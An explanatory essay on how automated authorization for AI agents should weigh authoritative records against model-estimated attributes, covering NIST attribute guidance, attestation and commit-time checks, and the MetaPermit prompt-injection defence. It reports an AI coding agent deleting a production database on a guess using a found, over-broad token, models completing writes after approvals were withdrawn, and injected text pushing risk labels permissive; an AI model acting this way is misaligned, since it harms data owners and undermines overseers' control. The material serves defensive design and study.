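# Model estimates and authoritative records in automated decisions

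## What the decision reads: recorded facts, model estimates and suppliers' declarations

Many computer systems decide whether to allow an action by checking a label. For example, a program may refuse to export a database labelled "high sensitivity", or run a command labelled "low risk" without anyone's approval. Somebody may have entered the label in a register and may be accountable for it, or a language model may have guessed it from the database's name or the command's text. Designers of AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools such as a mail client or a cloud provider's controls) may be tempted to use guesses because the model is already running and can produce a label for almost anything. Designers disagree about how much weight to give these guesses.

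### Attribute-based access control

The disagreement arises within an older scheme, attribute-based access control, which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) described for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST writes technical guidance for federal agencies. In their definition, a system decides each request by checking attributes against a policy. The attributes describe the subject (whoever is asking), the object (the thing they want to use), the operation and sometimes the circumstances, such as the time of day. Each attribute is a name with a value, such as role = nurse practitioner or record type = heart patient.

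A nurse practitioner in a hospital's cardiology department tries to open a patient's file. The enforcement point intercepts the request and holds it. The decision point fetches the nurse's role and department from the staff directory and the file's type from the file store, then applies a rule that cardiology's nurse practitioners may view the files of heart patients. It returns a decision, and the enforcement point opens the file or refuses. The decision point is also called a policy engine, which is a program that applies fixed rules to attributes and returns the same decision whenever it gets the same inputs.

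Systems for AI agents follow this outline loosely. In the classical scheme, an operation such as "read" or "delete" is an item on a fixed list and has no attributes of its own, whereas agent systems also label tools and commands, for example as "destructive" or "low risk". They may also allow verdicts other than yes and no. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (2026), an open format for checks on agents, provides for allow, warn, deny and escalate.

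The scheme is attractive because nobody has to write a rule for each nurse. When a support worker qualifies, someone changes one value and the access decisions change accordingly. But this also means that whoever sets the value in effect makes the decision. Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2019), in *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems*, point out that a wrong value gives the wrong access whether it got there "through complacency, error, delay, or malice". A reliable policy engine doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee covers only what happens after it receives the value.

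### One deletion under three sources

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete the storage left over from last month's tests. The agent finds a volume (a virtual disk at a cloud provider) named "checkout-tmp-2", assumes from the name that it is test storage, and calls a tool to delete it. But the company's resource register lists the volume as production, meaning that a live service depends on it. This example is invented but modeled on a real deletion at the company PocketOS.

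Before any deletion goes through, the host checks it. "Host" here means the software and the organisation that run the agent and hold the facts about its users, tools and resources. This host has three rules:

1. Allow a deletion if the volume's stage is "test".
2. Allow a deletion if the tool can reverse it.
3. Block every other deletion.

The values for "stage" and "reversible" could come from three sources, and these rules don't specify which.

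An authoritative record, or simply a record, is the value held by the party responsible for the fact, such as the entry in the resource register. A model estimate is a value that a language model or other classifier infers from text or context, as the agent's model did from the volume's name. A publisher's declaration is a value that a tool's supplier states about its own tool and that the host has not checked. Let the supplier of the deletion tool state in its listing that deletions are reversible, because the service keeps deleted volumes for a week. The host has never tried to restore one, so it has no record of its own on the point. If it then consults one source at a time, and treats a missing value as a failure to satisfy the rule, it gets these verdicts:

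| Source consulted | Value found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Resource register (record) | stage = production | Block, by rule 3 |
| The agent's model (estimate) | stage = test | Allow, by rule 1 |
| The tool's supplier (declaration) | reversible = yes | Allow, by rule 2 |

In all three cases the log would record a correct application of the rules, so an auditor who checked only the engine would find nothing wrong.

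The table does not show which source is right about the volume. If the engineers moved the live service elsewhere in spring and forgot to update the register, the model's guess was correct and the block is a nuisance. The opposite mistake is worse. If someone has put customer data on a volume that the register still lists as test storage, the official entry will allow the deletion.

A host can at least keep the sources separate, as Microsoft's format does by giving them different fields in the policy engine's input. A "snapshot" contains what the host supplies, which can include the user's roles, the sensitivity of the data, earlier tool calls and the state of any approval. "Annotations" contain evidence that the system gathers just before the check, for instance from classifiers or from language models used as judges. A "tool" field contains the tool's name, clearance and security labels.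 A rule can then use the stage given in the snapshot and ignore what a classifier inferred from the volume's name. But the separation depends on people filling in the fields carefully. In Microsoft's worked example, the author of the configuration file sets the clearance of an e-mail tool. An author who copied a supplier's claim into that file unchecked would make a declaration look like the host's own judgement.

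### What makes a record authoritative

An authoritative record has a responsible owner, controls on changes, and a date. Storing a value in a database doesn't make it authoritative, since a database can also hold a model's estimates. NIST's guidance covers ownership, change control and dating.

In the 2019 guidance, Hu and colleagues have the owner or custodian of a resource set its attributes, typically when the resource is created. They expect different authorities to manage different attributes of people. For example, the security office is responsible for clearances and human resources for names. They also ask for formal rules on who may create, update or delete a value, and for a log of every change. The party making a request must not be able to modify the resource's attributes and so influence the decision, just as an employee must not be able to edit their own clearance. In the deletion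 case the agent is the requester, so when the host takes "stage = test" from the agent's own model, the agent has supplied the attribute that decides its request.

The date matters because values become outdated. Hu and colleagues want hosts to refresh values against ground truth, on a schedule or on demand, and to know how often that happens.

*Attribute Metadata* (Grassi, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2018), also written for NIST, turns such concerns into fields that can be sent with a value. Eight of its fifteen fields help in deciding whether to believe the value. Three describe provenance, or where the value came from: who first created it, who is passing it on, and its "pedigree". Two record who verified it and how. The other three give the dates of its last verification, last refresh and expiry.

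Pedigree has four possible entries. A driver's licence number is "authoritative" if it comes straight from the state office that issued the licence, "sourced" if it comes from a data broker, and "self-asserted" if the driver typed it into a form. The fourth entry, "derived", covers values worked out from other data, such as a home address that a ride-hailing app infers from where a customer's rides begin and end. A model estimate closely fits "derived". A publisher's declaration is nearest to "self-asserted", with a supplier in place of the driver.

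In the main example, an Army employee with a Secret clearance asks to open a document on an Air Force system. Ordinarily, the Air Force system would receive only the word "Secret" from the Army. With the extra fields, its policy can require that the clearance originated in the Department of Defense and that somebody verified it against an authoritative database within the last six months. The employee passes because her clearance was last verified three weeks before the request, but she would fail if it had last been verified two years before.

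This scheme should not be relied on too heavily. Every field in it is optional, and Grassi and colleagues confined it to attributes of people, excluding the labelling of objects and data. Applying it to storage volumes is an extension by analogy that NIST did not make. The extension seems fair because the same questions apply (who set this, who checked it, and when).

Hu and colleagues offer a rough scale of how much confidence to place in each kind of source. Self-reported values and third-party public sources rank low, an authenticated source ranks in the middle, and the original source ranks high, as does an authenticated source backed by a service agreement. In their example, a person's self-reported clearance level may be enough for a request for public information but not for access to a sensitive system. The scale does not include a language model's inference, which is part of why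 there is room for argument about how much confidence to place in one.

The word "authoritative" tends to blur who stands behind a value with whether the value is true. A lender can be sure that a credit score came from a particular agency and still think the score is wrong. Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) relies on cryptographically signed facts with expiry times. He concedes that a valid signature proves that the source vouched for a fact, but the fact may still be untrue or may change before the action runs.

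A record can come from a machine as well as a person. A formula produces a credit score, but the score is a record because an agency issues it, keeps it and answers for it. Organisations have also long used automated scanners to label files. If a company has a model classify ten thousand volumes, and the owner of each volume reviews the result, signs it off and controls later changes, the labels become records. A register that anyone can edit, with no owner and no dates, has little claim to be authoritative, even if people typed every entry by hand.

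### Values that bind and claims that describe

Even a careful host must accept some values from the model, because in an agent system the model supplies nearly everything in a tool call. When an agent pays an invoice, for example, the model fills in the amount and the account number. A rule such as "payments above $1,000 need approval" can still safely rely on the amount the model wrote, because the payment service will transfer exactly that amount.

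Such a value determines what the action does. If the model misreads $150 as $1,500, it has made a mistake, but $1,500 is still the amount that would be paid. An attacker also gains little by falsifying the value, because someone who tricks the model into writing $900 to stay below the limit receives only $900. They might then try for ten payments of $900, which is a reason for the host to keep a running total in its own log. The e-mail example in Microsoft's specification works the same way. The rule blocks messages to outside recipients by checking the address in the call, which is where the message would go.

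"This is a test account" is a different sort of statement because it describes the account, and recording it does not make it true. If it is false and the system acts on it, real money or data is lost.

The deletion call contains both sorts. The volume's identifier binds because it determines which volume is deleted, while "stage = test" only describes the volume. This suggests that the host could take the identifier from the call and use it to look up the description elsewhere. Most checks against a register depend on being able to do this.

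A call's arguments are binding only if the tool executes exactly the call that the engine checked. Some arguments also bind only if the tool honours them. For example, many tools accept a "dry run" setting, which is supposed to make them report what they would do without doing it. An agent that turns it on makes the call harmless if the tool respects the setting, but until the host tests this, it has only the publisher's declaration to rely on.

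### What no register can hold

The stage of a volume, the expiry date of a licence and the owner of a file all exist before anyone makes a request, so a register can hold them. Some facts that link two parties can also be recorded in advance, such as "this engineer owns this volume".

A register cannot establish that "this call serves what the user asked". The engineer wanted the leftovers of last month's tests removed. Even a perfect register could show only whether the volume "checkout-tmp-2" is for testing or for production, not whether the engineer meant to include it, because that fact did not exist before the request and the call. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes conventional attributes, which describe individual entities or the state of the system, from its own, which describe how the user's request, the context and the proposed call relate to one another.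 Salfeld-Nebgen wants high-stakes actions to depend on attested facts, but he too lists among his model's limits that it cannot verify whether an agent's declared intent matches what its human principal wanted, so an agent could collect every signed fact it needs and still do the wrong thing.

Someone or something therefore has to interpret the request. A model could do it, or the engineer could, if the host shows her the volume's name and stage and asks her to confirm. Her answer would create a new record, with an owner and a date, covering only this deletion. But people will not tolerate such a question for every call in a long task.

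Sensitivity doesn't fit neatly into either group. Many registers hold entries such as "sensitivity = high", but each entry is somebody's judgement about a use they had in mind. Grassi and colleagues warn that the sensitivity of personal data depends on context. An organisation that receives a value should make its own assessment even when the sender considers the value harmless, partly because the organisation may combine it with other data. For example, a table of postcodes and a table of diagnoses might each deserve a low sensitivity label, but neither label covers the table an agent produces by joining them.

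There are three positions on how far a decision may rely on a model's estimate. The strictest is Salfeld-Nebgen's, that a high-stakes action should go ahead only if the authoritative sources have attested every fact it depends on. A deletion that requires "stage = test" therefore fails when the register's entry is "production". In Ma and colleagues' approach, a model estimates the attributes and fixed rules turn those estimates into a verdict. This gives an answer even for requests that the registers were not designed to cover, but whether the volume is deleted then depends on how good the estimate is. The third position, which Microsoft's separate fields make possible, is to use the record wherever one exists and the model where none does. The register's entry then determines whether "checkout-tmp-2" is production, and the model is used only to estimate whether deleting it is what the engineer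 asked for.

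## The case for deciding only on recorded facts

### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations and payments. According to its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an API token, a secret string that lets a program give a service instructions, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held production data, with a single call. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and the newest backup he could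 restore was three months old.

When Crane later asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession. It may well be accurate, but a language model explaining itself writes a plausible answer from the conversation so far rather than reading back a log of what led to the call. The claim that the agent guessed comes from the agent's own explanation, as Crane quotes it. The routine job, the credential mismatch and the token's original purpose come from Crane's account. Railway confirms the core of the story. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete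 a production volume.

The guess could do this much harm only because of the token. Crane says he created it to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could delete volumes. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens than this one, which gave access to the whole account, but he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both may be right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict access to one workspace, project or environment, but not to one kind of operation. So a token for managing the live site's domains might still have let the agent delete the live site's volume.

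The backups affected the damage but did not cause the deletion. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, so they were deleted too. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Crane confirmed on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

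The incident is therefore weaker evidence for relying on records than it first appears. A token limited to domain operations would have stopped the call without any check of a label. A delay before deletion would have made the call harmless, and Railway has since added one of 48 hours. Still, Railway's customers can keep production and staging in separate environments, so its systems probably recorded which one the call would affect, but nothing checked that record before the deletion went through.

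People make the same mistake. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer describes using the same call on April 13 to remove one of two conflicting volumes and mistakenly choosing the one that held the production data. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery window in the company's documentation applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. A host that had entered "reversible = yes" for the API call based on that documentation would have been wrong.

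### Facts that no transcript contains

If the agent's later explanation is right, Railway would have found a consistent and plausible plan to delete a staging volume even if it had read all of the agent's reasoning before the call went through. Railway could not have learned from that reasoning alone that the plan was mistaken, because what the volume was used for was a fact about Railway's systems.

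The core of the strict position, which Salfeld-Nebgen states in general form, is that whether an action is acceptable can depend on facts outside the agent's output. An agent about to deploy software may have chosen the right tool and filled in sensible arguments, but the deployment is still a mistake if the build failed its tests. A prescription can be medically sound and still illegal because the prescriber's licence has lapsed. If an agent writes exactly the same words in two runs, one where the build passed and one where it failed, a monitor that reads only those words must give the same verdict in both. It will therefore be wrong in one of them, however capable the monitor or honest the agent.

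The agent could look up the build result, and its transcript would then contain the fact, but the decision would already depend on a record. If the source can supply the value directly, there is little reason to rely on the agent's report of it, because the agent might misread the result or report one from an earlier build.

Another fair objection is that guesses carry information. Volumes with "tmp" in their names are mostly temporary, and a model that knows this will often be right. The strict position can accept this because it applies only to actions that are hard to undo and that depend on a fact somebody already holds. For those actions, even a good guess is a poor substitute for asking.

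Salfeld-Nebgen's precedent is the way institutions already treat powerful people. A prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid registration with the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Nobody audits the doctor's reasoning. But institutions can ignore that reasoning partly because a medical school and a licensing board tested her judgement years earlier, and her licence records that assessment. Salfeld-Nebgen's scheme includes no such assessment of the agent, so it has to rely more on the facts about each action than medicine does.

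### Institutional attestation

In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, the agent plans however it likes but holds no credentials for the actions that its organisation has designated as high-risk. For those it acts as a courier between the sources of the facts and a "hub" that decides:

1. The agent tells the hub which action it wants to take. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it requires.
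2. The agent goes to each source on the list. The source checks one condition and signs its answer, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the signed statements. The hub checks them and then applies a fixed rule to the facts they contain.
4. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a token that is good for this action only. The hub also adds the decision and the evidence to a log that would reveal later tampering.

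Each source signs its statements with a private key that only it holds, and the hub has the matching public key on file. If the agent changes anything in a statement, the signature no longer matches, so nobody has to trust the agent to pass the evidence on unaltered.

In the worked example, an agent has finished a feature and wants to deploy it to production. The hub requires statements from the build system, the code-review service and the security scanner. The rule has six conditions: the tests passed, they cover at least 80 percent of the code, at least two reviewers approved, no review comment is unresolved, and the scanner found no critical and no high-severity vulnerabilities. The build system's statement gives the tests as passed and the coverage as 94.2 percent, for request "int-7f3a", and expires at 12:05. Here is what would happen to some variations on it:

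| What the agent submits | What the hub does |
|---|---|
| A build statement in which the agent has raised the coverage from 74.2 to 94.2 | Rejects it, because the signature doesn't fit |
| A genuine build statement from yesterday's request | Rejects it, because the identifier is different |
| The right statement, at 12:06 | Rejects it as expired |
| Build and review statements but no security scan | Rejects the request as incomplete |
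| Three valid statements, with only one reviewer's approval | Accepts the evidence and refuses the deployment under the rule |
| Three valid statements that meet all six conditions | Allows the deployment |

The hub refuses by default, so a fact that nobody has recorded blocks the action just as a bad one does.

The build system's statement, as printed in the example, doesn't identify which version of the code the system tested, so whether the evidence matches the action depends on what the identifier stands for. They match if the agent asked to deploy version A and the hub will deploy nothing else. But if the agent asked only "to deploy", it could collect true statements about version A and then deploy version B.

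The design also accepts calculated facts, such as a drug dose. The agent runs approved code and submits a proof that this code produced this output. The proof doesn't show that the output is true, so if an organisation approved a classifier in this way, a model's estimate would enter the decision as if it were an attested fact.

Salfeld-Nebgen offers a proof of concept and worked examples for the design, but no measurements. The design also works only if the agent has no other way to act. The agent at PocketOS found a working token in a file, and an agent that did the same under this design could bypass the hub, so putting the check in the service that performs the action is safer.

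### Between the check and the action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, which requires the service to find a complete and current justification for the exact change at the moment it makes that change permanent. He wants to close a gap that Salfeld-Nebgen's expiry times only narrow, since an owner can still revoke an approval one second after signing it.

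A justification has up to five parts:

- a live approval that names the exact change;
- the facts which that approval assumed, such as the version of the document;
- any steps that must finish first;
- a match between the approved change and the one in the request;
- confirmation that nobody has cancelled the route by which the request arrived.

Different owners sign different parts. A program called CommitGate selects a complete justification. The service then checks again inside the same indivisible operation that writes the change, so nobody can revoke the approval between the check and the write.

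The parts of a justification must also be about the same thing, not just individually true. Suppose an owner approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which makes it version 8. The owner approves the change for version 8 too, then withdraws that second approval but leaves the first live. A host that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that matches the current version will find both. Each statement is signed and true, but no live approval covers version 8. The host has established that for every part $s$ some justification $J$ supplies it ($\forall s\,\exists J$), but it needed one justification that supplies every part ($\exists J\,\forall s$).

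Real products have acted on approvals that didn't fit the action. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered. For example, Cursor's installation dialog hid part of the command the user was approving. In the other five, the product kept relying on an approval after a change, as when OpenClaw ran a script whose content had changed since the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, so we can't infer from them how common the problem is.

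He also tested whether models notice such changes themselves. He gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered a fact it depended on. Depending on the run, the model got no signal, had a tool for checking the current status, or received a notice. No gate blocked the changes. The table shows how many runs the models completed by making a change that was no longer permitted.

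| Model | No signal | Status tool available | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the requests.)

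The results in the first column are partly due to the test's design. In 22 of the 36 runs, nothing the model could read would have revealed the change, so any completed task counted as unauthorized. In the other 14, the model's ordinary tools would have shown the change, yet the four models with full data still went ahead in 8 to 13 of them. I think the middle column is more useful to a designer who plans to instruct the agent to check the register first. Only GPT-5.6 Sol reliably made that check.

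The strongest result for the position comes from a test of LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. LangChain can pause a tool call until a person approves it, and then executes the call without checking the state again. Santos-Grueiro altered the relevant facts before the approved calls ran. In the 23 runs that reached this point, all 28 writes went through without authority. In matched runs with his check in place, the system refused all 28. Even a perfectly careful model could not have stopped the writes, because the model has no turn between the change and the execution.

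A check for withdrawn approvals should catch them, so the more useful finding is that agents usually recovered after a refusal. In the 20 refused runs with the four larger models, the agents reread the current state, then made 19 authorized writes and no unauthorized ones. In a separate coding test, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production before GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published their fixes. Without a permission check, all 12 publications went ahead, and the code passed its tests every time. With the check, nothing was published to production, and in 11 of the 12 runs the agent published to staging instead, which it had separate permission and instructions to do.

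CommitGate was only slightly slower than a simpler program that made the same decisions. It added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step and, on average, less than a millisecond to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. But both programs perform checks. For a host that currently checks nothing, the added delay would be a larger share of the 47 to 57 milliseconds.

The check also blocks some harmless work. When 16 requests for the same item arrived together, one succeeded and the other 15 failed, because the first write changed the version their approvals referred to. Some refusals in the LangChain tests came from edits to a field the task never used, because the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket.

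The gap between check and action reopens when one service holds the approval and another holds the resource. The approval service then issues a reservation, a single-use permission for the exact change, and the resource service uses it up as it writes. If the owner revokes the approval before the reservation is used, the reservation remains valid until it expires. A shorter expiry time narrows this gap but causes more legitimate requests to fail because they arrive too late.

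### Keeping the decision out of the model

An agent may be mistaken or badly informed, but it may also be under someone else's control. Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material a model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, to change what the model does. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) require that an agent be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes.

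They derive eight requirements. The one they treat as essential to the rest is that infrastructure outside the model must make every authorization decision. They explain, "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Their experiment adds less than their argument. They built a system in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what each agent may do, and all four of their attacks succeeded. They then added a broker, a program that gives each agent a token limited to its task and checks every call against it. The broker stopped all four attacks. Across 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all 8,100 under the shared token. Those figures follow largely from the design, since a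 token that lists one or two actions permits only those, and the experiment used no live model. The figures are still a good illustration of the problem at PocketOS, where a token meant for domains could also delete a database.

The requirement specifies who makes the decision but does not specify where the facts come from. A policy engine that took "stage = test" from the agent's model would still satisfy it, and an attacker who controls the model could write "test" and get the deletion approved. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built avoids this because it compares the call with the limits in the token and needs no description of the resource. If a rule needs such a description, that must also come from outside the model. Salfeld-Nebgen's signed statements provide one.

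### What the signed facts leave open

A signed statement can be false because a register contains an ordinary error or, as Salfeld-Nebgen concedes, because someone has compromised the source or stolen its key. Accurate statements can also mislead. In the deployment example, the agent that wrote the feature may also have written its tests, and tests that check nothing will pass. The build system would then correctly attest that the tests passed, even though the agent had in effect arranged that result. The two reviewers might catch this if they read the tests.

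One public record of the PocketOS case is misleading. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database dated April 27, describes the loss of the database and all its backups, although Crane announced the recovery that same day. The entry is dated and comes from a respected institution, but its summary is tagged "AI generated", so anyone who treated it as an authoritative record would be relying on a model's outdated account.

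Collecting the statements takes time as well. Salfeld-Nebgen thinks the delay and the engineering work are reasonable for high-stakes actions but may be excessive for routine ones. Santos-Grueiro's millisecond figures cover checking and transferring permission but not establishing the facts, so they don't settle whether the delay is excessive. A build system can quickly sign a result it already has, but if the tests haven't run or two reviewers haven't read the code, the agent must wait.

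Salfeld-Nebgen's hub governs only the actions that an organisation has listed as high-risk, and he leaves the list to each organisation's judgement. According to Crane, PocketOS didn't know that its domain token could delete a volume, so it would have had no reason to list the token's use as high-risk.

Even a good list needs something to match each call to an entry on it. The agent at PocketOS sent a web request containing a line of text that meant "delete this volume". Railway can easily recognise such a request because it has to interpret the text to carry it out. A company that supervises its agents from outside sees commands for many services, in many forms. Dantuluri and Sundi say that a production system must, among other things, translate real calls faithfully into the broker's categories. If the company uses a language model for this, the strict rule will cover only the actions that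 the model recognises as high-risk, so the model's estimate will determine whether anyone consults the records.

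## The case for letting a model estimate attributes under fixed rules

The second position accepts that decisions will depend on a model's estimates and limits the effect of a bad one. In MetaPermit, a design Ma and colleagues propose, the model can mislabel a call, but it can't write a rule or issue the verdict.

### Purposes that nobody listed

Suppose Alice asks her agent to refund Bob a $1,500 overpayment. To find the payment, the agent reads her transaction history, where an attacker, Eve, has posed as Alice and left a note requesting that $1,500 be sent to Eve. The agent could now use the same tool to send the same amount to either Bob or Eve, but Alice wants only the payment to Bob.

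A rule about the payment tool or a limit on the amount would allow both payments or block both. A list of approved payees would separate them only if somebody had already added Bob, along with everyone else Alice might need to pay. The organisation could instead write a rule for each purpose, such as "for a refund, pay only the person who overpaid". But users keep coming up with purposes that nobody anticipated when writing the rules, and no rule matches those requests.

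Signed facts don't help either. Eve's bank could sign a statement that the account is hers, but only Alice knows whether she meant to pay Eve, and she won't want to confirm every call.

Plain comparison is enough to check some attributes. In the banking task that Ma and colleagues use to derive one of their rules, the user gives the account number of the friend who overpaid, so a short program could check the recipient by comparing two strings. But the user doesn't state the amount, so the agent has to work it out from the transaction history, and judging whether it did so properly takes some understanding of the request.

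Ma and colleagues want the model to answer several narrow questions about the call rather than give a single verdict of "allow" or "deny". A single verdict would be simpler, but they object that it can differ between nearly identical tasks and that an attacker has to change only one answer.

### How MetaPermit decides

For each tool call, the model gives five attributes a value from a fixed list:

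| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Does the user want an action, or only a conversation? | action, conversation |
| How clear is the request? | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible |
| Does the action risk irreversible harm or a leak of private data? | high, low |
| Does this tool serve the request? | directly, as a necessary first step, as an optional extra, not at all |
| Do the call's arguments fit the request? | yes, no |

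The model estimates the attributes from the user's request, a trusted description of the tool, the call's arguments and the results of earlier tool calls. The first two attributes are supposed to depend only on the user's request, which an attacker can't edit. The other three also depend on the proposed call.

The policy engine then goes down a list of rules and applies the first one that fits:

1. Deny if the user didn't ask for an action.
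2. Deny if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool doesn't serve the request.
4. Deny if the arguments don't fit the request.
5. Deny if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
6. Deny if the risk is high and the tool is only an optional extra.
7. Allow if the risk is low.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool serves it directly or as a necessary first step.
9. Deny everything else.

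The values can combine in 96 ways, and the rules allow 8 of them. An auditor can therefore read every possible decision before the system goes live, which nobody can do with a model that answers "allow" or "deny" to free text. If the model returns something unreadable, the system treats the request as incomprehensible, risky and misaligned, so the engine denies the call.

When Alice's agent tries to pay Eve, the model should label the call as a high-risk action, the request as clear, and the tool as directly serving the request. But Alice never mentioned Eve, so the call's arguments don't fit the request and rule 4 blocks the payment. The agent receives the reason and tries again with Bob's account, and rule 8 allows the payment.

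Explaining why a call was denied seems to help the agent finish the user's task. In 70 attack cases chosen because they led to denials, the agent finished the task in 42 when it received the reason for the denial, in 37 when it received only notice of the denial, and in 35 when it received no feedback. Named labels also make mistakes easier to trace, because the log shows which value was wrong and which rule used it.

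However, none of the five attributes covers what a volume is used for, as the deletion of "checkout-tmp-2" illustrates. The engineer asked for a deletion and the tool deletes things, so the first three rules don't apply, and the risk is high. If the model labels "the storage left over from last month's tests" ambiguous, rule 5 blocks the call and the agent has to check with her. If it labels the request clear and relies on the volume's name to judge that the arguments fit, rule 8 allows the deletion. The model would have the register's entry only if the agent had already looked it up.

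### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, in which an agent handles tasks such as banking, travel booking and shopping while reading content with planted instructions. AgentDyn's tasks are longer and more open-ended. The researchers paired the 157 user tasks with attackers' goals and ran every pair with five styles of attack, which gave 7,545 cases for each model. In each run, the same model acted as the agent and supplied the labels.

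The evaluation compared the system with an unprotected agent and two earlier defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard. CaMeL has a model write a program for the task and restricts where outside data can flow. IPIGuard has the model plan its tool calls before it reads any outside data, then restricts it to that plan.

| Defence | MiniMax-M2.7: attacks succeeded | MiniMax-M2.7: user's task completed | Qwen3-235B: attacks succeeded | Qwen3-235B: user's task completed |
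|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.85% | 62.8% | 26.49% | 62.4% |
| MetaPermit | 0.08% | 53.9% | 0.00% | 50.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.27% | 25.8% | 0.46% | 42.2% |
| IPIGuard | 0.91% | 30.3% | 3.14% | 42.0% |

The 0.08 percent consists of six cases in which the benchmark's checker found the attacker's text in the model's private reasoning. In all six, the model was rejecting that text, and the agent made no harmful call. The Qwen3 results are better evidence that the defence works, because MiniMax resisted about 97 percent of the attacks without it.

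Both models completed fewer tasks under MetaPermit than without it, and nearly all of the loss came from AgentDyn. On AgentDojo, MiniMax's completion rate fell only from 72.0 to 69.4 percent, and Qwen3's rose, presumably because attacks had been disrupting the unprotected agent. Across AgentDyn's three groups of tasks, completion fell from 47.2 to 27.6 percent with MiniMax and from 58.5 to 14.5 percent with Qwen3.

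This is a problem for the argument, since open-ended requests were the reason for preferring estimates to rules written in advance. One likely cause is that AgentDyn's tasks sometimes require the agent to act on useful instructions from third parties, while MetaPermit's prompt instructs the model to distrust anything that appears only in tool results. The earlier defences did even worse. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with either model, and IPIGuard completed very few. But Ma and colleagues ran both defences without modifying them, and they attribute much of CaMeL's poor performance with MiniMax to incomplete programs that stopped after fetching the data.

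The protection also depends on the model that supplies the labels. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B and the same rules, attacks succeeded in 1.5 percent of cases overall and in 5.8 percent of the banking cases. Without protection, 9.0 percent succeeded overall, so the rules still helped, but they couldn't make up for the smaller model's worse labels.

### How stable the labels are

Ma and colleagues submitted 50 authorization queries 20 times each, with identical inputs, to check whether the engine gets the same values. All five labels stayed the same across the 20 runs for only 3 queries (6 percent). The final verdict stayed the same for 21 (42 percent), because many label changes made no difference under the rules. When the same model gave a verdict directly, the verdict stayed the same for 16 queries (32 percent).

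The rules remove some of the variation in the model's labels, but for 29 of the 50 queries the same call could still be allowed on one occasion and denied on another. That is five fewer queries than when the model gives the verdict directly. Ma and colleagues describe the result as "31% more consistent" because the share of queries decided consistently was 42% with the rules and 32% without them. They left the setting that controls the model's randomness at the provider's default, so a lower setting might make the labels more consistent.

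The comparison with a direct verdict is also less clean than MetaPermit suggests. It says that only the required output differed, but the two prompts it prints differ in other ways. The MetaPermit prompt defines each attribute at length, warns that tool results may contain planted instructions and tells the model to ignore them. The prompt for the direct verdict is a few lines long and has no such warning. In a separate test on matched samples, the labels again did better than the direct verdict, with 45.7 against 42.0 percent of tasks completed on MiniMax and 29.3 against 12.8 percent on Qwen3. Some of that gap may be due to the fuller instructions.

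Ma and colleagues tested the labels under attack by giving the labelling model 95 harmful calls directly, without using the agent. They included hostile text written to obtain permissive labels, and compared the labels with those the model gave without the text.

| Attribute | Calls in which the label became permissive |
|---|---|
| Risk | 16.8% |
| Action or conversation | 2.1% |
| Clarity of the request | 1.1% |
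| Tool serves the request | 0% |
| Arguments fit the request | 0% |

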